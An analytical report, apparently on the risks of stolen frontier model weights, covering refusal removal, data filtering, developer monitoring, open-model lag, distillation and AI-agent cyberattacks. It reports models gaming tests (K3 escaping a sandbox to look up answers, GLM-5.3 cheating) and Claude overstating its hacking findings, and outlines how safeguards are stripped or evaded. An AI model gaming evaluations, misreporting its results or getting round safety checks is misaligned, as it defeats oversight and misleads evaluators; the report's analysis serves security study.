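The games are much simpler than getting a stolen model to perform fully. ARC Prize warns that they have fixed rules and clear goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. An agent working on a stolen model might have to find an error that makes answers only slightly worse, using dozens of chips that cost money every hour, with no published scores to show what the right result would be.

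K3's release is harder to interpret. Engineers from several organisations worked on supporting it in July 2026, when capable coding agents were already available. At launch, vLLM's version depended on so many unfinished components that users could run it only from a ready-made package. This suggests the work still needed specialists. But one independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made some of K3's kernels faster on H100s, and vLLM tested and built on his changes within a day. vLLM does not say how much of the code agents wrote, so the episode can't show how well a thief would manage with agents and no specialists.

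Agents probably help a moderately skilled thief most. Somebody who has run large open-weight models could give an agent well-defined jobs and recognise a bad result. A beginner might not know whether the stolen model was working properly. A state with experienced engineers would save time by using agents, but could do the work without them.

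## Which safeguards a stolen copy would lack

A thief would need their own chips and software to run the model but would have no reason to recreate the developer's safeguards. The table shows which safeguards a stolen copy would lack from the start and which the thief would have to remove or work around.

| Safeguard | Where it is | In a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block harmful requests and answers | Developer's servers | Absent |
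| Monitoring and records of use | Developer's servers | Absent |
| Checks on who and where a customer is | Developer's servers | Absent |
| Account bans | Developer's servers | Absent |
| Fixing or withdrawing the model | Developer's servers | Absent |
| Refusal training | Weights | Present until the thief removes it |
| Gaps in knowledge left by filtering the training data | Weights | Present until the thief teaches the model what is missing |

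A developer can supply classifiers with an open-weight model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "trivial" for users to disable. A thief who stole the classifiers along with the weights could therefore disable them just as easily.

A developer also can't repair a copy it doesn't control. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Likewise, if somebody finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's refusals) after a theft, the developer can train its own model to resist it, but the jailbreak will keep working on the stolen copy.

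### Removing the refusals

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 open-weight models would keep refusing harmful requests after being tampered with. It tried nine tampering methods on every model, with 40 settings of each. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

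For every model, including the five hardened ones, at least one method pushed the score above 0.74 while lowering the score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Hossain and colleagues also found that heavier tampering could produce a model that complied with everything but was too weakened to be much help. A thief who ruined a stolen model this way would probably notice, because when the general test score fell by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions usually did too.

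These results may make tampering look easier than it would be on a frontier model. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights, and the published scores are the best of up to 360 attempts per model. That many attempts would be expensive on a model the size of Kimi K3. The grader also judged whether an answer was convincing, and a convincing answer may not work.

But other evidence suggests that a thief would not need hundreds of attempts. OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, with little damage to its other abilities. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a common term for models altered to stop them refusing. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company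 Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. He sells protection against such tampering, and "every" may be an exaggeration. But the volunteers who make these versions have far less money than most of the thieves in RAND's table.

Undoing tamper-resistant training appears to cost little. According to Hossain and colleagues, the best of these defences held for only several hundred steps of further training when other teams tested them, although developers have often claimed thousands or even tens of thousands. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 6.9 billion weights for about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two H200 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, that comes to about $140, so several hundred steps would have cost less than $10.

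K3 uses about 15 times as many weights for each token, so several hundred training steps would cost perhaps $150 if the chips worked as efficiently. They probably wouldn't, and training usually takes more memory than running a model, so a thief might need more chips for training than for anything else. Even a hundred times that cost would be less than the $46,000 it takes to run one copy of K3 for a month on Hyperstack's chips. Finding someone who knows how to train a model of that size would be harder than paying for the training.

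### Knowledge the model never had

Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing documents on the subject before training. If this works, a thief has to teach the model that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology. They listed terms from papers related to biological threats and flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. The stricter version of their filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and restored the ones it classified as harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered text and compared them with a model trained on everything.

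The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. On the harder form of the test, they did no better than chance. Even after O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, they still fell well short of the unfiltered model. They also resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

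The attack that the filtered models withstood cost about $140 and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. Anyone who can afford to run a stolen frontier model can afford a much larger attack. The result shows that filtering is far better than the alternatives, but not that it would stop a well-funded thief.

Filtering also has a gap that is easy to exploit. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when given one. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood further training together with a supplied passage. They suggest that a model that has to look things up adds little, since its user could have done the searching. That is true of a single fact, but a model that can find 50 papers and explain them to a beginner would be more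 useful than a search engine alone.

Researchers have since tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the training text, then interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. To measure resistance, they counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match one trained on everything.

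| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows quickly with model size, which is encouraging for developers. The suppression barely harmed the models' general abilities, though the largest model got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

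But 2 million tokens is very little text. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, or about 20 billion tokens for the largest, and undoing that model's suppression took roughly 0.01% of that amount. The figure for the smallest model was about 0.017%, so the protection did not improve with size relative to the amount of training text. If 0.01% also applied to a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, Ord's figure for a GPT-4-level model, a thief would need about a billion tokens on the missing subject. Processing that much text would take little compute, but finding it might be harder for a narrow subject. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack held only about 150 million tokens, which they went through twice.

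The two experiments are hard to compare. Filtering alone survived 300 million tokens in one and only 100,000 in the other, probably because the models in the second were so small that there was little medical knowledge to catch up with. Neither experiment used models close to frontier size, and it is uncertain how the results would carry over to frontier models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduces performance on the removed subject more in larger models, but their largest had only 1.8 billion weights.

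More importantly, the models most worth stealing may not have such gaps. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and that nobody knows whether it can remove knowledge of how to attack computers while keeping knowledge of how to defend them. A developer that wants to sell its model to biologists and security teams has a reason to keep those subjects in the training data and control access on its servers instead. Some leading developers say they filter their training data, but when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed those statements in 2025, none gave precise details of what the developer had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

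### What a developer can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes how people had misused its Claude models over the previous eight months. It includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic believes no company had disclosed such evidence before.

One case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application came from civilian researchers but named a military institute as the place of work, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities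 and other AI companies.

A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

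With stolen weights, that researcher could have used the strongest model from the start. Anthropic would have had no blocked request to prompt an investigation, no account to ban and no messages to read afterwards. CBS News makes a similar point about open-weight models, and says the disclosure came about partly because Claude runs on a system Anthropic oversees.

The cases are better evidence of what monitoring can find than of danger. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and, in most cases, the exact agents, so outsiders can't check its judgement. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work.

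### Closed services are misused too

A sceptic could reply that people already get past the safeguards that theft would remove, and much of Anthropic's account supports this. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of being banned and soon had new accounts under new identities. The platform also began using a competitor's more permissive model for biology questions that Claude would refuse. In a third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

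The classifiers interfered little in the last two cases, which concerned toxins. Anthropic had designed them to keep beginners away from known biological weapons, and says that no classifier can reliably tell an expert's good intentions from bad ones. It concludes that it can safely offer help with the most advanced biology only to users it has vetted.

Bans have similar limits. Anthropic says that Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs for distillation, and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. A criminal group spent about three weeks using a key stolen from one of its victims. Anyone able to steal weights from a frontier developer could surely set up a few false accounts, which is much easier.

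A user who gets in with a false account still has to get past the classifiers to obtain the most dangerous help. One company trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and Anthropic says it rejected the vast majority. Some techniques worked, and the company then used them on a large scale. A determined organisation can therefore get through, but only after thousands of failures that the developer can see and learn from. These requests were aimed at copying Claude's reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how hard it would be to get help with a weapon.

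Mindgard's work on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, gives another rough measure. Without retraining the model, the company got it to produce information on bombs, chemical weapons and terrorist plots. CBS News reports that this took a week, but not whether anyone checked the information. Someone who did the same to a stolen copy would need to do it only once. On a closed service, the developer might notice during the week, close the account and block the method.

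The safeguards on closed services also block some legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

How much theft adds therefore depends on the request. For work that looks like ordinary science or programming, a fake account already gives most of what a stolen copy would, though the developer might detect the misuse. Theft adds much more for plainly dangerous requests and for models the developer doesn't sell. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, and all the biology cases for which it names a model involved weaker ones. It can only report what it detected, but this is consistent with its strongest safeguards having kept people away from its strongest models.

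Theft also hides the model's use from its developer. Anthropic found a group in Yemen using Claude to write rocket guidance software. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and passed on what it knew. A group with its own copy could have kept working and asked the model what went wrong as many times as it liked.

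### Tying the weights to the hardware

Encryption can reduce the risk from theft by making a copy of stored weights useless to anyone without the key. Weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because the chips have to compute with the unencrypted values.

Confidential computing is meant to solve that problem by having the processor decrypt the weights only inside a protected area, after the hardware has proved that it is running approved software. Nvidia has built this feature into its data-centre chips since the H100, and RAND recommended in 2024 that developers use it to protect weights. But a developer would have to apply it to every copy, including those that researchers need to change and study while training and testing the model. An employee who can approve software could also approve a program that copies the weights out.

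Once decrypted, the weights are not tied to the developer's chips. One possible safeguard is to build a secret into the chips and train the model to give correct answers only with that secret. Researchers have tried this on small image-recognition networks, but it remains a long way from use on a frontier model. A thief might also be able to retrain the model to work without the secret, much as people now retrain models to stop refusing.

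## What theft adds when open models are months behind

Nobody can monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a thief who wants an unsupervised model may not need to steal one. Theft gains the thief almost nothing if the best open model is already as good as the stolen one. Otherwise, the thief's advantage lasts until an equally good open model comes out, which might be five months later.

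This is the marginal argument against worrying about theft. It blames the theft only for what the thief does before an equal model is free to download, because after that the thief could have done the same without stealing anything. The length of that period is roughly

window = lead + lag − delay

The lead is the time from the theft to the model's release, the lag is the time from release until an equal open model appears, and the delay is the time the thief needs to get the stolen copy working. Suppose someone steals a model 3 months before its release, and an open model matches it 5 months after. The thief has it for 8 months before anyone can download its equal. Spending 1 month on inference software would leave 7 months of use, and spending about 3, as volunteers needed for Qwen3-Next, would leave about 5. Someone who steals the same model 4 months after release has at most 1 month before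 the open model appears.

If a thief publishes the weights, everyone gets the model's capabilities months before open models would have provided them. What a state gains from theft also depends on the unreleased models its own companies have built, because it can use those too.

### How long the lag is

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many test results into one number. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, gives a lag of three months for October 2025 and longer lags for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes an Epoch index of hacking ability alone. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another general index and found that GLM-5.2,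 an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Lambert gave a much wider range for the lag in Interconnects in April, and AISI published its own study of hacking ability in July.

| Source | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Interconnects, April 2026 | General ability, counted from when a closed lab has it | 6 to 18 |
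| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Lambert's range is longer partly because he counts from when a capability exists inside a closed lab, while the others count from release. The 8 months in the example above would fall within his range, even though the open model came only 5 months after release. His range is also an informal judgement, and later in the same essay he asked whether open models were really staying within 6 to 9 months of closed ones on hacking.

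The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If Epoch's general index had the same bias, its four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The analysis also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly. Benchmarks can also miss weaknesses. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed the best closed models on the standard tests, but that he had noticed some brittleness.

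A particular stolen model can also stay ahead of open models for longer than a short average lag suggests. To calculate a lag, researchers usually take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. But a stolen model's lead lasts until an open model reaches the stolen model's score, which may be higher. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Someone who stole Gemini 3 Pro on its release day would still have had a slightly higher-scoring model when K2.6 came out, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

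Epoch also puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so "four months behind" may make open models sound closer than they are.

The time open models take to catch up has varied a lot from one advance to the next. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A thief can't know in advance how long open models will take to match a stolen one.

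### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

The AISI study is the most useful of these for judging what theft adds, because hacking is one of the main things people fear a thief would use a stolen model for. AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

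AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Closed model it matched on the 70 tasks | Result on the 32-step attack | Estimated cost of one full run |
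|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, from 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, from just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, from 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, from 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in tests of open models from January to September 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

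A run with either Opus model cost about $85. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These are estimates based on the developers' list prices, although AISI ran the open models through other companies. The lower cost may be another reason to download an open model instead of stealing a closed one, at least for tasks the open model can do.

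The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model might do worse against a real company. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It considers the simulated attack weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it had only a few such simulations. It also warned that the result was not a prediction of how soon open models would match the jump in ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

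### How fast open models caught up with Mythos Preview

That jump was large. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, and later in 6 of 10.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in late July, did much better than GLM-5.2 but did not catch up with the best closed models. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that K3 finished the attack in 1 of 10 runs. By then the best two closed models were finishing it in 6 and 7. K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious result on that test is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target computer. K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did so for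 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and by one measure it caught up with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so on this measure the lag was between four and five months.

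Barry's result suggests a longer lag. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February 2026, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. Epoch's index covers more kinds of hacking than ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits but not at hacking in general. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has complained to the US government about Chinese developers, which gives it a reason to emphasise the test on which GLM-5.3 looked most dangerous.

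Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 5 November. Colville, an analyst at the research institute ASPI, reports that about five months after Anthropic's Mythos 5 appeared, K3.1 Pro scored only 3 percentage points below it on one important hacking benchmark. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open model on its own hacking tests.

Some of these scores may be too high because models cheat. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* describes a test by the company Frontier Security in which K3 found a way onto the internet and looked up the answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that some of the model's correct answers in tests by the security company Irregular came from cheating. Closed models have escaped from tests too, so it is hard to say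 whether cheating makes open models' lag look shorter than it is.

Open models seem to take about four to seven months to match closed ones at a particular hacking skill, and may take longer to match them overall.

### Models that no customer can use

Holding a model back gives a thief a longer lead, but it may shorten the lag between the model's release and an open equivalent, because open developers keep improving their own models in the meantime. It can also slow those developers down. Chinese companies reportedly train on the outputs of American models, which they can't do with a model they can't access. Holding a model back also removes the easiest alternative to theft, which is opening a false account with the developer. Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so for most people the choice was between stealing it and waiting for something like GLM-5.3.

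GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September over safety concerns, is harder to assess. It has no public scores, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how far ahead of open models it is. The figures above would be a poor guide to its ability or to how many months a thief's advantage would last.

### What defenders can do with the time

Early access for defenders can make a stolen model less useful without shortening the window. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies and other organisations that maintain important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview to hack would have been searching for many of the same flaws, and would have had fewer to exploit each time a defender repaired one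 first.

In the earlier example, the thief has the model three months before release. If the developer gives defenders access two months before release, the thief is ahead of them for only one month. After that, both sides have the same model, and the defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems.

However, finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between Mozilla publishing a repair for its Firefox browser and users receiving it. They gave GLM-5.3 the published repairs, and it identified the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read any file on the victim's computer. Defenders with early access will publish more repairs, and attackers can learn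 from them using a model they can download for free.

Early access probably helps less against biological weapons. A software company can release a fix within days, but a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks takes much longer than eight months to develop.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is a substitute for theft that doesn't require breaking into anything. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it has made their models much quicker and cheaper to develop. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude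 Fable 5 to train K3. They also call DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for about $6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data.

Some details in the advisory look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory's account of which model helped to train which, though it doesn't refute the main accusation.

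In June, Anthropic complained about distillation to the Senate Banking Committee. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, or about 1.7 million a day.

80,000 Hours reports an estimate that, based on computing power alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones, twice the actual gap of six and a half months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which would explain the entire difference and leave no role for good engineering. That seems to overstate distillation's effect. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, an American official considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one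 factor, along with better algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A distiller sees only the answers a model gives, and the developer's safeguards block some of the most dangerous ones. That may be why K3 did so badly at building exploits, as The Decoder's headline, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, suggests. But Z.ai is also on the agencies' list, and a month later its GLM-5.3 could build exploits. Either Z.ai found another way to teach the skill or the skill came with better programming. Lambert had expected something like this, guessing in April that most of what a model needs for hacking comes from being very good at writing code, which a developer can teach with public data.

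Unlike a distiller, a thief gets a copy that has the full abilities of the original from the first day it runs. The developer also can't tamper with the stolen copy's answers, whereas the agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter the responses they give to suspected distillers.

If measures like that succeed, open models will probably fall further behind, since Chinese companies make most of the best ones. Stolen weights would then be worth more, so American developers need to consider distillation and theft together. Based on figures that 80,000 Hours reports, stopping distillation completely could increase the lag from six and a half months towards 13, giving a thief who took a model on its release day about twice as long before others caught up.

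### Whether the free models will keep coming

The marginal argument assumes that someone will release an equal open model. In October and November 2026 that became less certain.

China's commerce ministry proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg, add that the draft could restrict the use abroad of language models that the ministry considers "world-leading". According to The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the draft would also limit tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. It was still open for public comment at the end of October, and its effect on ordinary open-weight releases depends on the final wording.

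Companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data and said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

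Moonshot's results suggest that this kind of caution has limited effect. On the company's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions, so the filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points. Other improvements raised it far more, since K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%, according to Colville. Moonshot attributed much of the gain to better programming data. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures, but they fit Lambert's guess about where hacking skill comes from.

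Withholding weights would have a much larger effect. If Alibaba's decision became the norm, the best models in China would be closed too, so there would be more closed models to steal, and people outside China might wait a year or more for an open model equal to the best American one. The Chinese government wouldn't need to wait, because it could presumably use its own companies' unreleased models. A longer lag in open models would therefore make theft more valuable to a criminal group or a small state than to China.

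But China has reasons to keep releasing models. Colville reports that the Chinese premier praised open-source technology as a way for the world to share the benefits of AI at a conference in early November, just as Moonshot was releasing K3.1 Pro. Releasing weights has also made Chinese models popular abroad. The most likely outcome may be that China keeps publishing models a little behind its best.

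### The letter for open weights and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026 Microsoft organised a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, to discourage the US government from restricting open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

The letter argues that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, because closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and thieves or hackers can breach them. It also says that if only a few companies hold the most advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure, and that open weights let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and asks officials not to confuse it with misappropriation.

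Anthropic did not sign. Three days later Amodei replied that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, and that people might misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia and Amazon profit when people run open models on their chips and servers, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Business Standard says OpenAI has reportedly asked the government to consider restricting open models built through unauthorised distillation, yet OpenAI signed a letter that defends distillation.

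The letter is right that closed models can be breached, and open release does remove the reason to steal a model. But open release gives everyone the weights, just as a thief would by publishing them. Theft is a worry only if the model is dangerous, and in that case open release is a bad way to protect against it unless it helps defenders more than attackers.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its head, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, calls that claim overstated. He says hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

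### From "open models are close" to "theft matters little"

People who doubt that theft matters can point to K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download and which scores within a few points of Mythos 5. They are probably right that, as of November 2026, stealing Mythos 5 for hacking no longer adds much.

Theft can still matter a lot when open models are only a few months behind, because those months can mean a large gap in ability. In July the best open model could not build any exploits of the most serious kind on ExploitBench, while the best closed models could build them for about half the flaws. A thief who stole one of those closed models that month would have had an ability that no open model offered, and hackers can do a lot of damage in a few months.

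Publishing a dangerous model early also does harm, even if everyone would have got it eventually. If people use a freely available model for ten serious attacks a year, a thief who publishes it eight months early causes six or seven extra attacks, assuming they do not replace later ones.

Thieves who keep their access to a developer's servers can take each new model as it appears, and so stay ahead of open models for as long as the access lasts. Repeated theft is more plausible for a state than for a criminal group, and the published lags are little help in estimating how much it would be worth.

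Open models are also a poor source of reassurance. If an open model is as dangerous as a stolen one, the theft adds little harm only because the harm is already possible. A developer could excuse weak security by saying that an equivalent open model will soon be out, and the company planning to release that model could say that thieves will get the closed one anyway. Each would be using the other's risk to dismiss its own, and people who wanted to misuse such a model could end up with both.

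## Whether a working model turns into real harm

A stolen model does no harm until somebody acts on its output. Nobody has publicly caught a thief running stolen frontier weights, so the nearest evidence comes from people who already use capable models with few or no safeguards. Hacking cases from the past year provide a good deal of this evidence. There is much less on biological weapons, mainly one laboratory trial and a developer's judgement of its own model.

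### A state-linked group using Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted the first large cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI model. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, says that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

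That percentage is hard to interpret, because a model that runs thousands of routine checks can perform most of the steps while a person makes most of the important decisions. Anthropic also said that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that others could use to check its account, and suspected the company of advertising its product.

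These doubts matter less than they did, because other companies have since described attacks of the same kind that used other developers' models.

### Two hundred targets in eleven days

The largest of these began on 17 October 2026. The security company CrowdStrike attributes it to Vapor Panda, an espionage group it links to China. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. Its targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

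Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a free harness for testing network security that a programmer had put online in July. The harness ran mostly on a DeepSeek model and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator chose the targets and set the goals. A main agent then divided the work among other agents, which kept a shared record of their findings and tried another route when one failed. The operator gave further instructions in Chinese at decision points.

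The agents worked much faster than a person could. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). In a report quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike says the agents probably let one operator use more techniques on more targets than would be feasible by hand.

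The attacks' success rate is less clear. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine organisations and then operated inside their networks, which is fewer than one in twenty of the targets. But the company also told reporters that the group had compromised about 140 organisations, or 70%. That figure includes break-ins of which CrowdStrike was only moderately confident. The nine confirmed cases are the safer figure because CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but nine serious intrusions in 11 days is still a lot for one operation.

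Before the agents attacked a Greek government body, the group's operator also gave them a file exported from the body's mail server in 2022, which contained keys that had probably never been changed. The operator later added another key from a 2024 leak. The agents read mailboxes and reached the internal network, but they might not have managed either without this material.

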